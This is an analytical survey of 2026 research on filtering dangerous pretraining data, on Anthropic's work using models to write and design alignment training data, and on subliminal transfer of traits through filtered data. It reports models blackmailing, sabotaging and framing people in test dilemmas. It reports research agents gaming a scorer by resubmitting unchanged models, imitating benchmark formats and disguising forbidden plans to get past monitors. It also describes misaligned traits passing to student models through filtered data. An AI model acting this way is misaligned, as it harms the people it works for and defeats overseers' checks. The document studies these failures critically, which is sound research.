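Chen and colleagues tried six methods of scoring a document for harm, some of them closely related. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, like the constitutional classifiers. Another gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written constitution and asked it to flag documents that broke the rules. A third compared two models' predictions of the same text, on the theory that a model trained on a lot of weapons material would predict such text better. The methods that needed less computing power were a simple program that learns from pairs of neighbouring words and a list of names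 to treat with caution.

To rank these methods, the team needed documents labeled harmful or harmless. It had none, so it generated them. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, an exam-style test. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from the helpful-only version of the same model. The team labeled each answer according to its question, so nobody had to judge the answers individually.

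The researchers compared the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The formula gives more weight to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, which gives an F1 of 0.61, compared with an ordinary average of 0.71.

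Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its constitution scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers left the list of names out of the ranking because it was not meant to cover every kind of harm. Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so the small classifier scanned everything. The researchers tried it alone, with Sonnet as a second step, and with the list of names as an additional trigger.

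They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on the WMDP questions. The small classifier alone worked best. At the team's preferred threshold, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Anthropic describes as a 33% relative reduction. The questions have four choices, so a model that guesses should score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, a 33% drop.

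Measuring the reduction relative to guessing is reasonable, because no filter can be expected to push a model's accuracy below that level. But a reader who sees only "33%" may imagine a much larger change than 2.9 points. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The team also chose the filter's threshold after seeing how it performed at several, which tends to exaggerate the reported effect.

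Another weakness of the 25% baseline is that always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions would beat both of Anthropic's models. Chen and colleagues do not describe removing questions with such shortcuts, so some of the 8.7 points may reflect guessing from these shortcuts, which a filter could hardly remove. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a reduction of 42% on multiple choice and just over 100% when the model rated answers separately. The experiments used different models and questions, so this doesn't show that one filter is better.

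Chen and colleagues found that filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, or on ordinary chemistry and biology, where they had expected losses first.

### Why the best score did not make the best filter

Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so Sonnet, which had ranked first, apparently undid the filtering by the second-ranked small classifier. Presumably Sonnet reviewed only documents that the classifier had already flagged, since it was too expensive to run on the rest. In that case it could only put documents back, and it must have put back many that helped models answer the weapons questions.

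Chen and colleagues suggest that the real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones used to test the classifier, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Each synthetic document answered a single exam question, so it probably kept to one subject and stated its point plainly. A real corpus might contain a 300-page history of a chemical company with two pages on wartime gas, or a forum thread in which one reply out of forty is dangerous. A classifier can do very well on the synthetic documents and still handle mixed documents like these inconsistently.

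They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt. The fine-tuned classifier had seen many labelled examples and could pick up distinctions that nobody had written into the constitution. The two explanations fit together, because a loosely worded rule causes many more errors on doubtful cases than on clear ones.

The test may also have favoured Sonnet, which wrote the harmless documents and then classified them along with harmful ones written by its helpful-only version. Its own writing about chemistry might have been easier for it to classify than anyone else's. The team did not test this, though it could have done so fairly easily by having another company's model write a second set of documents. In any case, with scores of 0.96 and 0.94, the test was too easy to show much about which classifier was better.

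Generated test data had misled Anthropic less seriously with its nuclear classifier, which did well on generated prompts and then flagged people discussing the news. Real traffic exposed that problem quickly. A pretraining filter's mistakes don't surface this way, because nobody reads the corpus. Anthropic discovered the problem with its pretraining filter by pretraining models on each version of the data, which few others can afford. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. A university group that could pay only for the synthetic test would have chosen the two-step filter and reported an excellent F1.

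Members of Anthropic's team read samples of the documents that the filter had flagged and found that they contained the kind of information the team wanted to remove. This is good evidence about the filter's precision, since readers would easily have noticed harmless documents in the samples. As in DeepMind's red-teaming study, the check provides no evidence about what the classifier missed.

Checking for missed documents is much harder. Suppose one in 10,000 documents that pass the filter is dangerous. Someone who reads 1,000 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding one, and would probably conclude that the filter was working. Reading documents that scored just below the threshold, or that one classifier flagged and another let through, would be more useful. If Sonnet was putting documents back, spending a few hours reading those might have revealed the problem before pretraining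 began.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove the 300-page company history as a whole. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small for tests of dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove models' medical knowledge without reducing their knowledge of biology.

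In the invented sentence "The power failed at six, and the nurse inserted the catheter by torchlight," a token filter would pick out "inserted the catheter" and leave the rest. In one version of the method, those words stay in the model's input, but the model doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a marker replaces them in the input.

Rathi and Radford used models to label text word by word, which people rarely do. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe what each feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B responded to, and Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which descriptions were medical. This left about 600 features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next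 to a medical token. Rathi and Radford set these rules mostly by looking at the results. They then trained a much smaller classifier on the labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

Filtering whole documents was wasteful, because a document classifier marked 18% of the corpus as medical but only half of the tokens in those documents were. Token filtering also removed more of the model's medical knowledge. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 to match document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in more distant subjects.

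Rathi and Radford then added errors to their labels by flipping some at random. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed far more text. A large enough model still learned most of the harmless material from the remaining text, but performance dropped somewhat in every subject.

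When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled only whole documents or sentences, and every token inherited that label, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on finer labels. A large token classifier trained on a small one's imperfect labels also outperformed the small one, but document classifiers did not improve in this way.

These results are encouraging for anyone who has to use a model's labels, but they don't remove the worry about Anthropic's synthetic test. A classifier that misses every document of one kind leaves a whole subject in the corpus, and randomly flipping labels doesn't reproduce that error. The researchers also measured errors against the autoencoder's labels, which themselves came from several models. They also needed labellers far more capable than the models they were training, which a laboratory filtering data for its most advanced model doesn't have.

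Shilov and colleagues studied the effect of missed documents directly. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering worked well when it caught every Spanish story, but its effect dropped quickly when it missed even a few. Their alternative keeps all the text. During training, documents labeled harmful can change only a small reserved part of the model, which the researchers erase at the end. Missed documents mostly affect the same part, so erasing it also removes much of what the model learned from them. In a test on Wikipedia, the method slowed learning of general subjects by about 6%. The models had at most 254 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for models a thousand times larger.

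### Who decides what is dangerous

O'Brien and colleagues state that they did not try to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable biology. They left that to the makers of WMDP, who chose the papers that Llama turned into a list of terms. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the subjects in their medical exams, so they counted virology and neurology as medicine but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy.

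Defining dangerous knowledge by the same benchmark that tests for it makes a filter's success easier to measure but also easier to overstate. *Deep Ignorance* built its keyword list from papers supplied by WMDP and measured the filter with WMDP questions. Anthropic's experiment used WMDP questions to produce the harmful test documents and again in the final evaluation. A low score shows that a model lacks the knowledge that WMDP's makers had in mind, but it is little evidence about dangerous knowledge that they overlooked or left out because it was too dangerous to publish.

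In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) left more of the decision to named people. Fifteen specialists with doctorates at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved each by consensus after three rounds of review. They divided biology into three levels. The narrowest covers knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe, which they would remove from training data and refuse to ordinary users. The next covers research that has legitimate uses but could be misused, such as general methods of engineering viruses, which they would restrict to scientists whose identity a company has checked. They would leave everything else open to everyone, including basic questions about alarming subjects.

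The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* does not make these distinctions, because a vaccine trial and a dangerous protocol can contain the same two terms. A filter built on SecureBio's levels would need a classifier that can tell the levels apart, and 542 prompts are too few to train one. Developers would probably have a model generate more examples from the experts' categories. They would then have the same problem as Anthropic, which is how to test the classifier on real documents.

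The specialists may also be too close to the subject. People who work on biological weapons see risks that others miss, but most of the harm falls on others when a hospital researcher gets a useless answer. *BioTIER* partly addresses this objection by including 144 prompts that a model should always answer, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for public rules on newly created data about pathogens. Under existing American policy, scientists have had to judge whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, and careful people can disagree about that. The proposal calls for rules clear enough that similar data gets similar treatment wherever it is, including outside government-funded institutions. A list of terms is perfectly consistent, but it treats "inactivated vaccine"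 as a warning sign every time.

### The science that goes with it

O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of the documents they removed. One is a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, another is a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a third is a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The keyword list flagged all three, and the classifier then marked them for removal, partly because the team had set it to remove any document it rated more than about 1% likely to be risky.

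Losing the basketball article does no harm, but losing the scientific papers, which account for most of the removals from the annealing data, is more serious. The printed examples include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from people with hepatitis B, and a summary of research on why patients reject transplanted lungs. None of them looks like weapons research to a lay reader. A model trained without such papers will be less useful to the doctors who treat these patients, and general tests would barely show the difference because few of their questions are so specialised.

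When a classifier wrongly refuses a scientist, the company can change the threshold or give the scientist special access, as Anthropic did in loosening the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5. A gap in training data is harder to fix. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could keep two versions of a closed model, a filtered one for the public and one with full knowledge for trusted users. To avoid pretraining twice, it could train the filtered model further on the missing material to make the second version. O'Brien and colleagues point to a simpler option. A filtered model can still use a document it is given, so a company could connect the model to a library of the removed papers for trusted scientists.

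Neither arrangement suits an open-weight model, because its developer can't choose who uses it. The losses affect every user, and a more precise filter is the only real remedy. O'Brien and colleagues expect better engineering to provide one. Their own weaker filter supports this, since it kept nearly half of the flagged annealing documents with almost no reduction in safety.

Outside scientists could help by looking through the discarded documents for work in their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues withheld those documents as a precaution, but they started from public text and released their code, so a determined outsider could rebuild much of the collection. Anthropic published neither its corpus nor its trained filter, so outside scientists cannot find out what was left out of its models' training data.

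## Anthropic's 2026 alignment studies: models that write and design training data

For the classifiers and filters, people chose the method and models supplied examples or labels. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, models did more of the work. In the first, Claude wrote most of the text that researchers used to correct its behaviour, but the researchers decided what kind of text to try. In the second, agents built on Claude also made that decision. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, such as by searching the web, writing code and running experiments.

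### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained later versions not to do this. The study used three tests in which the model was tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

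The researchers mostly blame the misbehavior on a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations where the model uses tools. They think Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

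The researchers first trained a model on near copies of the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of dilemmas, and a judge model discarded the transcripts in which the assistant gave in to temptation. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour made surprisingly little difference. The researchers then had Claude answer under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but in the second it also explained its reasons, and training on that set worked much better.

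The third kind of text reversed the roles. A user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice.

| Training text | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, answered with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Near copies, answered with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

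The result from the advice is the most convincing because the advice looks so little like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near copies of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the near copies. Training on copies of a test can therefore make the test useless as a warning while leaving much of the misbehavior in place.

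Claude did nearly every step of writing the advice. It picked relevant principles from its constitution, invented scenarios for each, and wrote and revised the user's message. It then drafted an answer, which a fresh copy of Claude rewrote to fit the constitution better. In one transcript, which Anthropic chose at random and published, a security specialist at a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

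Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Skipping the revision of the users' messages instead gave a rate of 2%, an increase within the margin of error compared with the full process. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from one model revising another's answers.

Somebody at Anthropic evidently read much of the early output, because the instructions for revising it include detailed complaints. Those complaints were that too many system prompts began with "You are" and that the simulated users wrote long, tidy messages and introduced themselves by name. But Kutasov and colleagues judged the finished dataset by how the trained model behaved, and they don't describe anyone checking a sample of it.

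They chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because Claude Opus 4, though more capable, was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. This precaution makes sense if a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless.

### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of AI in general. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand narrower types. It wrote documents of each type about an AI that follows the constitution, then rewrote and scored them. The researchers kept those with high scores. Claude was instructed to write some critical documents as well as favourable ones, and not to invent facts about the outside world or use names like Chen and Sarah, which it overused.

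The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was high because these models had received only a little general chat training, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The reduction lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The researchers generated the first stories with a model that had only been pretrained. Their prompt introduced each story as one "that Claude has written", which was untrue but presumably helped the model continue in the right manner. Readers need both the published prompt and the description beside it to tell which model wrote what. A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters coping well with criticism and difficult conversations. Adding it reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological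 content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

### Agents that choose the method

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 decide how to correct a model. They chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The models to be corrected were small open ones with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the work went as follows:

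1. Four agents survey the published research and write a recipe for each method they find.
2. Five other agents read the survey and a briefing. The briefing names the benchmarks and gives the model's current scores but contains no test questions.
3. Each agent picks a method and writes a "mini-paper" that explains the idea and the training data. The system freezes this text before any results exist, so the agent can't invent a better rationale afterwards.
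4. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a more capable model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the mini-paper.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes and sends it to a separate program for scoring.
6. The score goes onto a shared forum, where the other agents can copy and extend the method. The agent then starts again with its notes, for up to 48 hours in total.

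The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The scoring program takes the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks. Because the shares are multiplied, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent gains nothing by neglecting one of them.

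In the best method for reducing deception, the agent designed pairs of prompts from facts that the small model knew but contradicted under pressure. One prompt in each pair contained a false statement and the other a true one. To give an invented example, one might mention that Sydney is Australia's capital and the other that Canberra is. The training answers correct the false statement and accept the true one. Without the prompts containing true statements, the model might have learned to contradict people whether or not they were right.

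Nearly all the agents' methods used the small model's own answers or labels produced by simple rules. The agents mostly followed published work, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were versions of one approach.

### What the held-back tests found

Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, in a user account that the agents' programs had no permission to read. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. When agents had only one visible benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over this way.

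The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, so Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provides cleaner evidence. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods helped on almost every failure and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so this result lacks a human check independent of Anthropic's models.

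The small models' scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, and under five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. The scoring program disqualified a method only if it clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, and with so few test questions it could miss a drop of up to 11 or 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report these drops in an appendix but write in the abstract that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, which seems generous.

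Another monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was among the reported methods. Claude Opus 4.8 again did the final review, so the figure includes only cheating that it recognised in copies of itself.

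### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write the idea up, as long as the concept was their own. The team then implemented the 30 ideas and scored them the same way. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training.

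The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Comparing the researchers' ideas with each agent's first attempt would have been fairer.

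For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method also both, at their core, trained the model to give its own honest answer whether or not someone was pressuring it. Most of the difference between 20% and 85% must then come from the details, which the agents could keep adjusting but the researchers couldn't.

Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. This is weak evidence against the value of human guidance, because agents given an idea could drop it after a fair try, and both groups had read the same survey of mostly human research.

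The researchers list other limits. Their benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their volunteers may not have been the strongest people in the field. The method works only on failures that someone already knows how to measure.

### Filling a dataset and designing one

When a model only writes the examples in a dataset, people have already decided what belongs in it. HaloGuard's developers had a written rule for each harmful subject, so anyone could check an example against its rule. An agent that designs a dataset also decides what the examples should teach. A reader can still check whether the examples match the plan in the agent's mini-paper, but that plan may be bad, and there is no earlier plan written by a person to compare it with.

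In one experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on them scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours raising the score on the same audit, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it is.

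A person could approve such a dataset based on the 65% figure without having read the examples or chosen the idea behind them. In the main study, people focused on the tests instead, reading roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. This is a sensible use of their time if the tests cover everything that matters. Otherwise, people can miss problems. For example, anyone who looked only at whether a method had passed would have missed the lost ability to follow instructions.

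Defenders of the approach can point out that nobody reads a dataset of a million examples anyway, and that the mini-papers explain each design better than many human researchers explain theirs. A specialist could read one mini-paper in ten minutes and spot a foolish plan. But reading all 1,601 would take about 270 hours, and people will be tempted to read only the ones on the most successful designs.

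The danger is greater where no benchmark exists. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite this argument as a reason for limiting their work to failures that have benchmarks.

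### Can models do the reviewing?

If people can't read every proposal, models might read them instead. The monitors in the August study checked code against fixed rules, which is much easier than judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested models on that judgment.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four people reading each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, a model had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

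The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They combined different people's scores to get this figure, because often no single outside researcher had read both proposals. For the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. However, these pairs were selected because somebody felt sure about them. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and in 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal.

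Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think models put too much weight on how closely a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

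The *IdeaTaste* benchmark (2026) compared papers that people published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from research available in 2025. The proposals covered the same tasks and general methods as the papers but rarely included the concrete approaches that the researchers used.

Neither benchmark measures whether an idea is good. TASTE's labels are opinions, and its researchers might have marked down some of the agents' winning methods. When a benchmark can show whether an idea works, as it could for the ten failures, poor taste wastes little more than computing time. For work that no benchmark can test, a laboratory would have to rely on reviewers' judgement, and on this evidence the models tested were not ready to replace human reviewers.

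### What the reports disclosed

Conference rules on which uses of AI authors must disclose apply only to papers submitted to the conference. Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* on its own blog, so no outside editor could require an AI-use statement, and the post has none. *Teaching Claude Why* describes how the data was made, including which model wrote the advice, the order of the steps, the effect of leaving some out, and many of the prompts in full, but not whether a model helped with the post's code or prose. The datasets are not public, apart from examples.

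Chen, Wen and Kirchner name the models that did the research, monitoring and auditing, and released their code and benchmarks. The small models are open too, so an outsider who pays for access to Claude could repeat most of the study, but not the experiment on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8. Their paper has no AI-use statement either, although every agent in the study had to declare in its mini-paper which outside models its method used, and a monitor compared the mini-paper with the code.

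The wording of the August study also changed between blog post and paper, without a reviewer asking for it. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later paper dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized". The post said success was judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", while the paper instead refers to benchmarks chosen in advance.

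TASTE came out on the same blog on the same day, and its paper has a full AI-use statement. According to the statement, models wrote and filtered the proposals, sorted the transcripts of the researchers' discussions, and helped with code, figures, literature searches and the paper's text. The authors say they reviewed all of this work and take responsibility for it. The blog post mentions that Claude wrote the proposals, but only the paper discloses the help with code and writing.

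## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through filtered data

Kutasov and colleagues avoided having a badly behaved model write their training data, although they could have filtered out its bad examples. In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, gave a reason to doubt that such a filter is enough. The paper, which *Nature* published in April 2026, describes how a model acquired another model's preferences, and even its misbehaviour, from unrelated text.

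The paper concerns distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, often to make a cheaper version of a large model.

### The owl experiment

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. The researchers asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and asked it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal.

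According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. That student also trained on numbers written by GPT-4.1, so fine-tuning on numbers alone can't explain the difference. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes, so the signal must depend partly on their order.

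Preferences also passed through computer code and written reasoning about maths problems. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) point out in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the size of the effect varied by animal in both cases.

Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher they had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned, and also filtered out numbers with bad associations, probably including 666. The student still picked up the misbehaviour. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's reply to someone who had had enough of her husband. The quotation shows how bad the replies could be, but the article gives no rate for such replies.

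### Why the subject of the text does not matter

A model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so training that changes one behaviour usually changes others slightly. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this.

An invented model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls equals *a*, and the next number it writes equals *a* + 2*b*. Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls raises its *a* to 0.1, which also raises its next number from 0 to 0.1. Another copy, the student, starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's number. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it raises *b* twice as fast as *a*. When the student's number reaches 0.1, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.04, so the student has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls without any training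 on owls.

The general argument has the same form. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Teacher and student start from the same weights. Training gives the teacher its trait by changing those weights by a small amount, *t*.
2. On any prompt, the teacher's output shifts by about *Jt*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.
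3. The student trains to remove that difference. One small step of gradient descent on the squared error changes its weights by *s* = *ηJᵀJt*, where *η* is the step size.
4. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results: *s·t* = *η*|*Jt*|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's step, *t*. It moves towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the teacher's output on that prompt, whatever the prompt is about. Since *t* improved the teacher's score on the trait, a small student step partly in the same direction improves the student's score too. For the word probabilities that a language model produces, the formula has an extra term but the conclusion is the same.

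The proof assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, that the student imitates the teacher's outputs, and that the changes are small enough for the approximation in the second step to hold. It doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be tiny.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. If its next number equals 2*b* − *a*, for example, training it to write 0.1 lowers *a* to −0.02 and weakens its preference for owls. In the general version, the third step then involves two different tables, so the result of the fourth step is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

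### From one step to a whole training run

Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the weights that the proof assumes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using small networks that classify images. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights but trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs, which had no assigned meaning.

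The student then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% by chance, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism can operate over a full training run, at least in a small network.

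The owl experiment fits the theorem less neatly, because the teacher there had the same weights as the untrained student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain much of this mismatch in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, almost none of the preference transferred. Preferences for some animals, including raccoons and frogs, never transferred in their main model, and the vectors for those animals didn't steer the original model either.

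The published experiments mostly need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to noise. If a trait raises a teacher's chance of writing a 7 from 10% to 11%, a single written digit reveals almost nothing about the change. In the paper's experiments, students had to recover a known steering vector. Those that saw the teacher's full probabilities recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while those that saw only the written numbers did much worse even with tens of thousands. A developer can use the probabilities when distilling its own model, but someone who downloads a dataset usually gets only the text.

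### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The theorem gives reason to expect this, since the two models start from different weights, but the transfer could also have failed because the Qwen model was a poor learner.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, ruled that out in one case. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer general requests unrelated to counting. They trained another copy of the model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5% after training on the same kind of data, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

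Blank and colleagues' experiments point to the same conclusion. Steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had generated. Both models can represent a liking for cats, but this liking affects the numbers each model generates in different ways.

Subliminal learning doesn't always require shared starting weights. Madl trained students on the outputs of a teacher that favoured a particular commercial name, and removed the name from everything the students had to match. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Words with similar positions in the model's vocabulary carried the preference, and this can happen between different models because they arrange their vocabularies in similar ways.

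In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a modified set-up with ordinary prose and found that traits transferred between model families. The strength of the transfer depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same researchers, reported similar results "with some caveats". Gisler and colleagues object that associations with the subject had survived the filter in that earlier work. Prose can carry far more of these hints than a list of numbers, and any model can learn from them.

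### Reading the examples, and other remedies

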